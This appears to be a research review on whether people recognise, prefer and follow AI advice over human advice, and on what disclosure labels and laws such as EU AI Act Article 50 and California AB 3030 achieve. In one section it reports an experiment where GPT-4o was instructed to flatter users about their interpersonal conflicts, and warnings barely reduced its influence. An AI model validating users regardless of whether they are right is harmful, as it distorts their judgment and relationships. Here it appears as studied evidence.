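The table below compares the main cases. "Told" means the researchers named the adviser, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Study, AI model and year | Human comparison | Detection | Blind preference | Labelled preference | Deference | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4, 2024 | Philosophy students | 71% of pairs | AI | – | – | The same people prefer and detect, but at different times |
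| Garcia and colleagues, GPT-3.5, 2024 | Lay people | 64% and 71% of answers | AI in personal dilemmas, humans on non-moral questions | – | – | Suspicion goes with disagreement, but either could cause the other |
| Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4, 2026 | Professional ethicist | – | AI, slightly (53.7%) | Human, slightly (AI 46.8%) | – | Labels change choices |
| Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT, 2023 | Same text under a moral adviser's name | – | – | – | Strong under both names | People follow advice they know is an AI's |
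| Schneiders and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o, 2024 | Lawyers | AUC 0.59 | AI, by 0.49 and 0.26 points out of 9 | No reliable lead (0.12) | – | Different people prefer and detect |
| Shekar and colleagues, GPT-3, 2025 | Doctors online | AUC 0.51 | AI | – | – | People prefer advice they can't recognise |
| Robinson and colleagues, GPT-4 chatbots, 2024 | Urologists | AUC 0.58 | AI | – | – | The same people do both, but there are only five |
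| Dennstädt and colleagues, OpenBioLLM, 2025 | Senior oncologists | AUC 0.75 | Neither | – | – | Specialists detect without preferring |
| Krichevsky and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5, 2025 | Drug advice service | 99–100% | Human | – | – | Evaluators detect and reject |
| Cavalier and colleagues, GPT-3.5, 2025 | Physicians | – | AI | AI, by about 0.17 points out of 5 | – | Text and label have separate effects |
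| Musso and Kappes, unnamed AI, 2024 | Human adviser | Told | – | – | Equal | A stated preference need not affect deference |
| Greubel and colleagues, GPT-5 mini, 2026 | Other participants | Told | – | – | AI had more influence | People follow a known AI, even when it misleads them |
| Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 2026 | Reddit commenters | Well above false alarms | AI | – | – | The same raters do both, on average |
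| Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5, 2026 | Other participants | Told | – | AI | No reliable difference | People prefer an adviser they know is an AI |

No row has a result for all four measures, so anyone who claims that people recognise AI advice, prefer it and act on it is combining results from different studies.

When readers aren't told which answers come from an AI, their preference for the AI's answers depends more on the effort behind the human answers than on whether they can recognise the AI's. AI did well against students, forum commenters and doctors replying to strangers. It had little or no lead over a professional ethicist and senior oncologists, and it lost heavily to a service whose staff often spent an hour or more on an answer. Readers preferred GPT-4's moral passages even though they could recognise them, and they also preferred GPT-3's medical answers, which they could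 not recognise.

It's harder to say whether newer models have a larger lead, because several of them were compared with weak human advice. But the law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time, which suggests that current models can beat experts too.

### Shared cues

Readers could recognise AI advice by its length, structure and polish, and prefer it for the same qualities. Recognition and preference would then rise together without either causing the other.

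Some results fit this. In Kumar and colleagues' main study, raters scored GPT-4o's replies slightly higher than GPT-5's on most qualities and flagged GPT-4o's replies as AI more often. In Aharoni and colleagues' moral study, 48% of readers said afterwards that the passages differed in how rational they were, and rationality was one of the qualities on which GPT-4 had its largest leads.

But if the same cues let readers recognise AI advice and made them prefer it, removing those cues should weaken both effects. When Garcia and colleagues disguised GPT-3.5's answers, detection fell but the gap in agreement between AI and human answers stayed the same. In the undisguised answers, length, typos and first-person wording all influenced readers' guesses about the source, but none predicted agreement. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that these features did affect agreement, so the evidence on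 them conflicts.

The cues that reveal an AI overlap only partly with those that please readers. In Kumar and colleagues' second study, Reddit comments edited by GPT-5 were the most popular replies, although raters flagged them as AI less often than the replies based on GPT-4o's edits. In the finance experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, annotators could easily pick out the AI style, but readers liked it least. Shared cues probably still explain part of the pattern in some studies.

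### Weak detection

Readers may also be too unsure of the source for it to affect their ratings. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) found that raters couldn't tell unlabelled AI texts from human ones. The legal readers could, but only slightly better than chance. We can use a simple model to estimate how much that ability should have affected their ratings.

Suppose that a rating depends on how good the text seems and on how likely the reader thinks it is that an AI wrote it. Then:

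AI's lead = quality lead − (label penalty × difference in belief)

- The **quality lead** is how far ahead the AI's texts would be if readers held the same belief about the source of both.
- The **label penalty** is how much lower a text scores when readers are sure that an AI wrote it than when they are sure that a person did. It includes both AI aversion and human favouritism.
- The **difference in belief** is the share of AI texts that readers take for AI, minus the share of human texts that they take for AI. It is 1 when labels settle the question and 0 when readers are guessing.

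For yes-or-no guesses, the AUC is (1 + difference in belief) / 2, so an AUC of 0.59 gives a difference of 0.18. The legal study then supplies two equations:

- With labels: 0.12 = quality lead − label penalty
- Without labels: 0.49 = quality lead − (0.18 × label penalty)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.37 = 0.82 × label penalty. The penalty is therefore about 0.45 points and the quality lead about 0.57. Readers' own suspicions would have lowered ChatGPT's score by only 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.08 points.

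This model explains why people who seemed partly aware of the source gave different ratings from people who were told it, a difference Schneiders and colleagues found contradictory. Such a weak suspicion should have less than a fifth of the effect of a label. Even if the legal readers had detected the source as well as the oncologists did (AUC 0.75), ChatGPT would still have led by about 0.35 points.

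Better detection could matter more where the AI's advantage is small, as it was when GPT-4 was compared with the ethicist Appiah. If the readers in that comparison were as good at detection as the legal readers, the same method implies that GPT-4's lead would disappear at an AUC of about 0.81.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The legal readers judged the source on a six-point scale, so treating their AUC as if it came from yes-or-no answers is only approximate. They were also different people from the raters, and people asked to guess the source probably look harder for clues. If the raters had no idea which texts were ChatGPT's, the penalty would be 0.37 and detection would not have lowered the ratings of its texts. Another assumption is that a reader who is 60% sure of an AI author marks the text down by 60% of the full penalty. If any hint of AI puts people off, detection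 would lower the ratings more.

The estimated loss from detection remains small when its inputs are varied. The label effect is the most uncertain input. The change of 0.37 has a margin of error of about 0.34 either way, so the loss could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.16 points. Using the average unlabelled lead from both legal experiments (0.35) instead of 0.49 lowers the estimate from 0.08 to 0.05 points.

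Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) allow a better check in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* because they put both labels on both kinds of text. Participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people, and rated how satisfied they would be with it on a five-point scale.

| Author of the advice | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
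|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |

GPT-4's texts scored 0.49 points higher than the human texts when both were labelled human and 0.39 higher when both were labelled AI, an average quality lead of 0.44. Changing the label from human to AI lowered the scores of GPT-4's texts by 0.22 points and those of the human texts by 0.12, an average penalty of 0.17. The model therefore predicts an unlabelled lead between 0.27, if readers always recognised the source, and 0.44, if they never did. The actual lead was 0.48, slightly above that range, but chance could easily explain the difference. Detection does not seem to have reduced GPT-4's lead here, which makes sense because the researchers had chosen the texts that sounded most human.

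In this experiment, the researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall what they had read about the authors. That left 268 people in the AI-label group and only 155 in the unlabelled group, so the groups may no longer be fully comparable.

People's limited ability to recognise AI advice can explain why suspicion made little difference in the legal study, but not why people preferred ChatGPT in the donation experiment, where everyone who talked to it knew what it was.

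### Human favouritism

Labels may narrow the AI's lead mainly by making people think better of human advice. The main evidence comes from a 2023 experiment on advertising. Ten professional writers at a large consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 wrote short advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and campaign messages on subjects such as recycling. About 1,200 people rated the texts. Those who knew nothing about the authors were more satisfied with ChatGPT's texts than with the professionals'.

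Learning that a professional had written a text raised people's satisfaction with it by 0.09 points out of 7 and the price they would pay for it by roughly a fifth. Learning that ChatGPT had written a text did not reliably change either, but ChatGPT's texts still did at least as well as the professionals'.

The researchers argue that people were favouring humans rather than responding to the firm's reputation. They cite another group, who knew that top professionals and ChatGPT had written the texts but not who had written which, and who did not rate the professionals' work any higher. But this group couldn't credit particular texts for their writers' expertise, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of credentials.

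Later comparisons suggest that credentials do matter. The changes below are relative to the same text, or set of texts, without a label.

| Study | Human label named | Effect of human label | Effect of AI label | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiders and colleagues | A lawyer | +0.56 | +0.19 | 1–9 |
| Meincke and colleagues | Appiah | +0.24 | −0.15 | 1–7 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | A human | +0.04 | −0.09 | 1–5 |
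| Festor and colleagues | A human | +0.04 | −0.17 | 1–5 |

Several of these changes could be due to chance, and the label effect in Festor and colleagues' study didn't meet their strict threshold for significance. Still, human labels helped most when they named an expert. A plain "human" label added almost nothing, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest this may be because readers already assume a human author. In that case, readers learn something new only from the AI label, and the label effect looks like AI aversion.

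Other studies also give mixed results. According to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*, lay people trusted accurate AI answers more when told a doctor had given them, while medical experts rated AI answers higher when they didn't know the source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found the effect stated in its title.

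In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style chose the AI's passages 47.8% of the time under correct labels and 61.5% when the AI's text had a human label. The gap was similar when the researchers described the AI as "award-winning". These two figures can't distinguish favouritism towards human authors from aversion to AI, because the false label both removed the AI's name and added a human's.

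Favouritism can explain why labels shrink an AI's lead, but not why the AI has a lead in quality without them. In the model, favouritism affects only how much of the label penalty comes from a bonus for humans and how much from a deduction for AI.

### Separate questions

Recognising who wrote a piece of advice is different from judging whether it helps. People who know that their adviser is an AI can still find its facts and reasons more useful than a stranger's short replies. This fits the cases where people's difficulty in recognising AI advice can't explain why they prefer it.

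The questions are not completely separate, however, because labels do change ratings, and probably more where authorship is part of a text's value. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people liked the same paintings less when they were labelled as AI-made. The explanations they list include that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to its maker. Someone asking whether a fence is legal has less reason to care about that effort or connection.

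Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, found a similar difference between kinds of writing. They asked 261 people in Japan for their impressions of the people who wrote texts such as thank-you letters, news articles and equipment tutorials, then asked again after disclosing that an AI had written or edited some share of the text. Participants' opinions of the writer's trustworthiness, competence, care and likability generally fell, most of all for social and personal writing. A tutorial that works is still useful whoever wrote it, but a thank-you letter loses much of its point if the sender didn't write it.

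Even for the same advice, the AI's lead can depend on whether people are asked about the text or its author. Participants in Festor and colleagues' study rated GPT-4's advice higher for quality and for recognising the friend's feelings. They did not rate it higher on whether its author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences.

The same view predicts that labels should have little effect on how people learn from advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied such learning with 377 Americans, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI judged the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. More accurate estimates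 raised their chance of a $6 bonus.

Participants left their answer unchanged 78.6% of the time. They made the largest changes when the AI contradicted a firm belief. When they had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When the AI contradicted a belief close to 50%, their estimate changed by only about 8 points. Half of the participants learned how accurate the AI was (about 76% overall), but this hardly changed how they revised their answers.

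Everyone in that experiment knew the advice came from an AI, so it can't show what effect a different label would have had. To examine that, Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). In four tasks that needed no special training, people had given a first answer, received identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and answered again. They revised their answers similarly under both labels.

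Kovach and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The advice was also a precise estimate, so its wording couldn't persuade anyone. But the evidence is consistent with the investment game, and partly with the trolley experiments. It suggests that the source of advice affects people's opinion of the adviser more than it affects what they learn from the advice.

In the face experiment, people who thought the AI was more accurate gave its advice more weight, and people who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less.

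An experiment that presents identical advice under different names can show whether the name matters, but not whether people would learn as much from an actual person. Real advice from another participant would often have differed from the AI's, because participants' first answers agreed with the AI's verdict on only 62.5% of the faces.

### What would make it a real puzzle

Someone can reasonably recognise an AI's advice and still prefer it if the advice seems better by more than the label penalty. It would be strange if someone confidently recognised an AI's text without marking it down, but marked down similar texts labelled as the AI's. Either recognising the AI would not affect that person's rating, or the label would affect it through something other than their belief about who wrote the text. For example, the label might remind people which answer they think they ought to give, as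 Schneiders and colleagues suspect.

No study in the table can show this, because none measures recognition, preference and the label effect in the same people. An experiment that did could work as follows:

1. Tell everyone at the start that people wrote some of the answers and an AI wrote the rest, so that a later question about the source doesn't come as a surprise.
2. Have each person rate at least 40 AI and 40 human answers without labels, spread over several sessions, and say after each rating how likely it is that an AI wrote the answer. With nine of each, as in the legal study, luck alone would give individual AUC scores a standard deviation of about 0.14, most of the 0.18 observed there. With 40 of each, it would be about 0.06.
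3. Mix in other answers with true labels, chosen at random, to measure each person's own label penalty.
4. Leave out the source question for another random set, to check whether asking it changes the ratings.
5. For a further random set, show the score that detection software gives the text, such as "70% likely to be AI".

The last step rules out a reader's liking for a text as the cause of the suspicion, because that liking can't affect which answers come with a score. Researchers could also use the scores to test the model's assumption that a moderate suspicion has a moderate effect.

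The key comparison would be between labelled AI texts and unlabelled texts that a person was almost sure came from an AI. If the person marked both down by about the same amount, weak detection and the higher quality of the AI texts would be enough to explain the pattern. If the person marked down only the labelled texts, people would be recognising unlabelled AI advice without letting that affect their judgment.

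## What disclosure labels and disclosure laws achieve

Lawmakers in the EU and California now require some providers of AI advice to tell people where it comes from. Such a notice can serve four aims:

- It can respect people's right to know. A patient may want to know who wrote a message about a scan, whatever he or she then does about it.
- It can prevent deception, because people who get no notice may take a machine for a person.
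- It can assign responsibility, by telling people who answers for the advice and whom to contact if it is wrong.
- It can improve judgment, if people who know the source rely on the advice more sensibly.

Of the aims a disclosure law can have, only improving judgment requires people to act differently after reading the notice. A label that changes no decisions can still achieve the others, so experiments on decisions can't settle whether a disclosure law is worth having.

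Official statements tend not to distinguish between these aims. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mention deception, manipulation, fraud, personal autonomy and informed decisions. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds that notices will help people "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* lists the aims of California's law as transparency, informed decision-making and accountability.

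Many people want the use of AI to be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, cite a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. People who answer such a survey may care about the subject more than most, but the figure is still very high.

### Whether labels change opinions and decisions

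*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of labels on personal advice. The 2,610 participants in the final sample had all been in a conflict with someone, for example because they had excluded a person or made someone uncomfortable. Each discussed a conflict over eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, so everyone received flattering advice.

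Some participants saw no label. Others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- The plain label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery warning said that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The strongest warning added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no label.

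| Response | Plain label | Flattery warning | Strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

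The plain label had no reliable effect on any outcome. Most people using a chat window in an online study probably assume a machine is answering, so they may have learned nothing new from the label. Both warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed what they thought about the conflict or what they intended to do about it.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but their results support a slightly weaker claim. The strongest warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.09, though only the effect on objectivity was statistically reliable. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the margins of error for the two warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they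 were in the right.

Even if a warning had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the largest the margin of error allows, most of the flattery's influence would remain. In the earlier experiment on imagined conflicts, flattery raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is around 1.5 points, the warning would reduce that increase by about 0.3 points.

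The researchers suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. None of the banners made people feel less understood or cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings. People may also assume that a general warning applies to others. Participants in the trolley experiments made a similar mistake when they thought that advice had changed other people's verdicts more than their own.

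People might discount a labelled argument about policy more readily than labelled flattery, which concerns their view of themselves. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labelled policy arguments on 1,601 Americans. Each read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views, to give the labels a good chance of making a difference.

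The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the increase by more than about 1.7 points. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this could also be due to chance. Older participants, however, responded less favourably to a message labelled as an AI's than to the same message labelled as a human expert's.

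The label did work very well at preventing deception about who wrote the message. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it.

Labels can also lower people's opinion of a text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with a one-sentence note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not reliably change support for the policy or concern about misinformation in general.

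The sample is a particular strength because the researchers drew it at random from British addresses, while most experiments on labels use volunteers from online survey sites. The result for policy support is less informative because one article may not have changed anyone's mind about basic income, so there may have been no persuasion for the label to reduce. The American experiment is better evidence on this point because its messages clearly did persuade people.

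The British researchers gave half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before showing them the article. This reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.16 points. Since the two groups were about equal in size, the label must have lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. When the survey took place in mid-2024, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label's effect may well be smaller now that far more people use the technology.

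### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that disclosing AI use also reduced trust in the people and organisations that used it. The research covered 13 experiments and more than 5,000 participants, according to a University of Arizona report, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

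Trust fell even when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory made no difference. Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job. This explanation fits professors and designers, because others expect them to do the work themselves. It applies less clearly to a chatbot that is openly presented as one. Participants in the donation experiment trusted ChatGPT more than the human advisers even though they knew it was an AI. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that disclosure doesn't always lower trust in news writing either.

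Still, the loss of trust gives professionals a reason to stay silent. Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a client's trust in an adviser by 18%, and being exposed by someone else lowers it by 30% (an invented figure). Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60% (0.18 / 0.30). Clients who can barely tell AI text from human text will seldom expose anyone, so an adviser who cares only about trust would usually say nothing.

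Voluntary disclosure also tends to fail where readers most want it. Fang and colleagues asked 727 people to imagine either reading or writing texts produced with AI. Readers considered disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer had let the AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less necessary.

### What the law requires

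The EU's main rule on AI advice is Article 50(1) of the AI Act. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but not this duty.

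The only delay within Article 50 was to a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks help software identify AI text, but readers can't see them, so they don't count as telling someone that an AI is answering.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities to add a notice when they use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed, according to the law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*.

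| | Article 50(1), EU | AB 3030, California |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2025 |
| Who must comply | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices |
| What people must learn | That they are dealing with an AI | That generative AI produced the message, and how to reach a human |
| When AI is obvious | No notice needed | No comparable exception among those BCLP lists |
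| When a human reviews the message | No notice needed if a person properly reviews and sends it | No notice needed if a licensed or certified provider reads and reviews it |

The Commission's guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, set out how it expects companies to meet the EU rule, but they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, it is not enough to include a sentence in the terms and conditions, use a vague word such as "assistant" or make a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

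In the guidelines, the Commission thinks that one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. It expects that providers will probably need to add periodic reminders where AI is more likely to mislead people, such as in financial advice, insurance, legal assistance and health advice. An investment chatbot would therefore probably have to repeat that it is an AI during a long conversation.

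Reminders can keep people from forgetting that they are talking to an AI. It is doubtful that they would lead to better investments, since the plain banner in the flattery experiment stayed on screen throughout and had no measurable effect. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", in which people see a banner so often that they stop noticing it.

Another part of Article 50 requires publishers to label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling doesn't count as review. A newspaper that printed GPT-4's replies in its advice column could leave them unlabelled if an editor had checked their substance and someone took editorial responsibility for them.

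### When the use of AI is "obvious"

The EU rule requires no notice if the use of AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". A loose reading would let a company omit the notice by assuming that a careful reader can recognise a chatbot by its writing, but the detection experiments show that this assumption is unsafe.

Take readers who detect AI about as well as those in the legal study, and who call 60% of AI answers and 42% of human answers AI. If they read equal numbers of each, their suspicions will be right only 59% of the time:

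0.60 / (0.60 + 0.42) = 0.59

These readers also knew that some of the answers came from an AI. Without a cue, few people suspect one. In the student study, only seven of the 286 readers named a non-human source. A patient or bank customer who receives a well-written reply is in much the same position.

The Commission avoids most of this problem by reading the exception narrowly. In its view, the exception should cover only cases with "almost no doubt left" about what a person is dealing with, and people who know that chatbots exist don't necessarily recognise one. It also rules out the exception for systems open to a public that includes children, elderly people or others who may find the AI less obvious. A helpdesk chatbot on a website must therefore identify itself as AI.

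The Commission's examples of obvious AI depend mostly on the setting. They include a coding assistant that only professional developers can use and a diagnostic tool for trained health professionals. People in those settings know they are using AI before they read its output. This makes the setting a much safer basis for an exception than the style of the text, which people often disagree about or misjudge.

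A court could still adopt a looser reading, because the guidelines aren't binding. But the exception saves companies very little, since a single line at the top of a chat costs almost nothing. A company that has to argue about whether its customers know they are talking to an AI would do better to tell them.

Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians showed that knowing a tool is AI doesn't protect even experts from its mistakes. The exception for diagnostic tools is reasonable in a rule meant to prevent deception, but hospitals need other safeguards against errors.

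### Messages that a clinician has reviewed

A clinic in California would not need to include a notice with AI replies edited as lightly as those in the Duke experiment, as long as a licensed provider had read and reviewed them. The EU rule would not require a notice either if the clinician properly reviewed the reply and sent it.

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to assign responsibility. A doctor who reviews and sends a message is responsible for its contents, as he or she would be for a letter drafted by a colleague. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to check what the AI has written, which may protect patients more than a notice would.

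It does much less to protect patients' right to know. Patients who would want to know that an AI wrote nearly every word of a message won't find out, and they probably can't tell from the text. Cavalier and colleagues' argument for telling all patients applies equally to reviewed and unreviewed drafts.

How well the exemption protects patients depends on how carefully clinicians review the drafts. A clinician rushing through fifty messages may approve a plausible mistake. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid the EU rule, but it's hard for an outsider to tell whether a clinician checked a draft carefully or just approved it. A clinic could test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch before the messages go out.

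A clinic notice that mentions both the AI and the reviewer would be more honest than silence, but the experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Schilke and Reimann suggest that it would not win back any trust.

### Notices that say more than "this is AI"

A plain label is a weak aid to judgment because it looks the same on good advice and bad. Even if it made people more sceptical, they would follow less of both.

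The index fund experiment can show when that would help. Suppose a label weakened the neutral chatbot's influence by a tenth, whichever fund it promoted. Investors would lose 2.4 of the 23.6 percentage points that good advice added to the share of correct choices, and avoid 2.9 of the 29.3 points that bad advice took away. Overall, the label would improve their choices only if more than about 45% of the advice was bad:

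2.36 / (2.36 + 2.93) = 0.45

About half of the advice in that experiment was deliberately misleading. Where an AI is usually right, a label that made people follow it less would do more harm than good, so the weak effects of plain labels on behaviour are not always a problem.

To improve judgment, a notice has to help people separate good advice from bad. In the experiment on guessing ages from photographs, telling people the AI's overall accuracy made little difference. An overall figure doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and it may have been close to what people already assumed. A notice that an AI is reliable on parking tickets but unreliable on custody disputes would be more useful, if someone had tested it on both.

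Disclosing a conflict of interest could help more if the notice were more specific than the bank's notice in the index fund experiment. If the bank disclosed that it earns £2.50 when a customer picks Provider B, investors would know exactly which recommendation to check. The experiment didn't test such a notice, so its benefit is only a reasonable guess.

Article 50(1) requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not how accurate it is or what commercial interests they have. The Commission points out that other EU laws still apply to AI services, including a ban on misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. A company that complies with Article 50(1) may still be breaking one of these laws.

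The flattery warning was also specific, describing exactly what the chatbot was about to do, but it had little effect on people's decisions. People could learn from it that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but not whether they were wrong this time. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies should change how the models behave, for example by having them ask questions or present other points of view before taking the user's side.

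### The case for labels that change no behaviour

The strongest reason for the law to require a plain label, even if it rarely changes decisions, is that people are entitled to some facts whether or not they act on them. If a clinic conceals that an AI wrote a message, the patient can legitimately complain even if knowing would not have changed whether they followed the advice. A minority will also act on the label, for example by asking for a person because they object to AI on principle. The average effect of a label can easily be close to zero even when a few people respond this way.

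Labels can also make it clearer who is responsible. California's notice must tell patients how to reach a human, which gives those with doubts an obvious next step. Under the EU guidelines, an AI agent that contacts people on someone's behalf must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, so people know where to take a complaint.

There is also a reason to make labels compulsory rather than voluntary. If disclosure reduces trust and undisclosed use usually goes unnoticed, honest advisers lose clients to those who hide their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure still reduces trust when it is compulsory, but a compulsory rule spreads the loss across everyone who uses AI and obeys the rule.

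Labels may give lawmakers and users a false sense of protection. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern about warnings, and their results justify it. The concern is a good reason to regulate bad advice directly, through testing and liability, but it only weakly supports letting companies conceal that advice comes from a machine.

A harder problem is how labels affect trust in unlabelled text. Wang and colleagues warn that people may trust such text too much because they assume that a person wrote it. Both laws leave room for this mistake. A patient used to seeing notices on AI messages could reasonably conclude that the doctor wrote a message without one, when it may be an AI draft that the doctor has read and approved.

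## When trust in an AI adviser is calibrated

Trust in an AI adviser is calibrated when people's reliance on it matches its accuracy. People can be badly calibrated by trusting a chatbot with everything or with nothing. They can learn from a label who wrote the advice, but to use it well they also need to know how often the adviser is right, and on which questions.

A person can follow right or wrong advice, or reject it and use their own answer:

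| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | A right answer | A wrong answer, and over-reliance if the person would have been right alone |
| The person uses their own answer | Under-reliance if that answer is wrong | A right answer if the person's own judgment is sound |

### A hundred questions

Suppose a person has 100 questions to answer, 80 routine and 20 rare. An AI is right on 90% of the routine questions and 50% of the rare ones. The person alone would be right on 65% of each kind.

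| Policy | Right on routine questions | Right on rare questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Always follow the AI | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Follow it only on routine questions | 72 | 13 | 85 |

Ignoring the AI altogether is by far the worst policy. Calibrated trust is the best, but it produces only three more right answers than always following the AI.

Calibrated trust also doesn't prevent every mistake. Someone who always follows the AI accepts 18 wrong answers. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person would have been right on about 12 of those questions. Following the AI only on routine questions reduces these cases of over-reliance to about five, but it also means rejecting right advice on three or four rare questions that the person then gets wrong. The person could avoid all these errors only by knowing which individual answers were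 wrong, and would then get about 94 right.

A source label cannot get anyone to 85, because it would look the same above all 100 answers. All it can change is the overall share of advice that the person follows. If that share is *f* for both kinds of question, then:

right answers = 65 + 17*f*

This reaches its maximum of 82 when *f* is 1. If a label led the person to follow 80% of the advice instead of all of it, they would get 3.4 fewer answers right. Readers who recognise the AI's style without a label face the same problem if its answers to rare and routine questions sound alike.

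To beat 82, the person needs some sign that a question is rare, and the sign has to be quite reliable. Answering a rare question alone raises the chance of being right by 15 percentage points, but answering a routine one alone lowers it by 25 points, and there are four times as many routine questions. The gain over always following is therefore:

gain = (3 × share of rare questions spotted) − (20 × share of routine questions mistaken for rare)

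A person who mistakes more than 15% of routine questions for rare ones will do worse than by always following the AI, even if they spot every rare question. Someone with only a vague sense of which questions are hard would do better to follow the AI every time.

### Whether the preference is irrational

It can seem irrational to recognise an AI's advice and still prefer it to a human's. The argument for that view needs several premises:

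1. The person recognises that the advice comes from an AI.
2. On this question, the AI is less likely to be right than the human adviser.
3. The person knows this, or has enough evidence to know it.
4. A rational person prefers the advice that is more likely to be right.
5. The person prefers the AI's advice.

If all five are true, the preference is irrational. They are seldom all true in the experiments.

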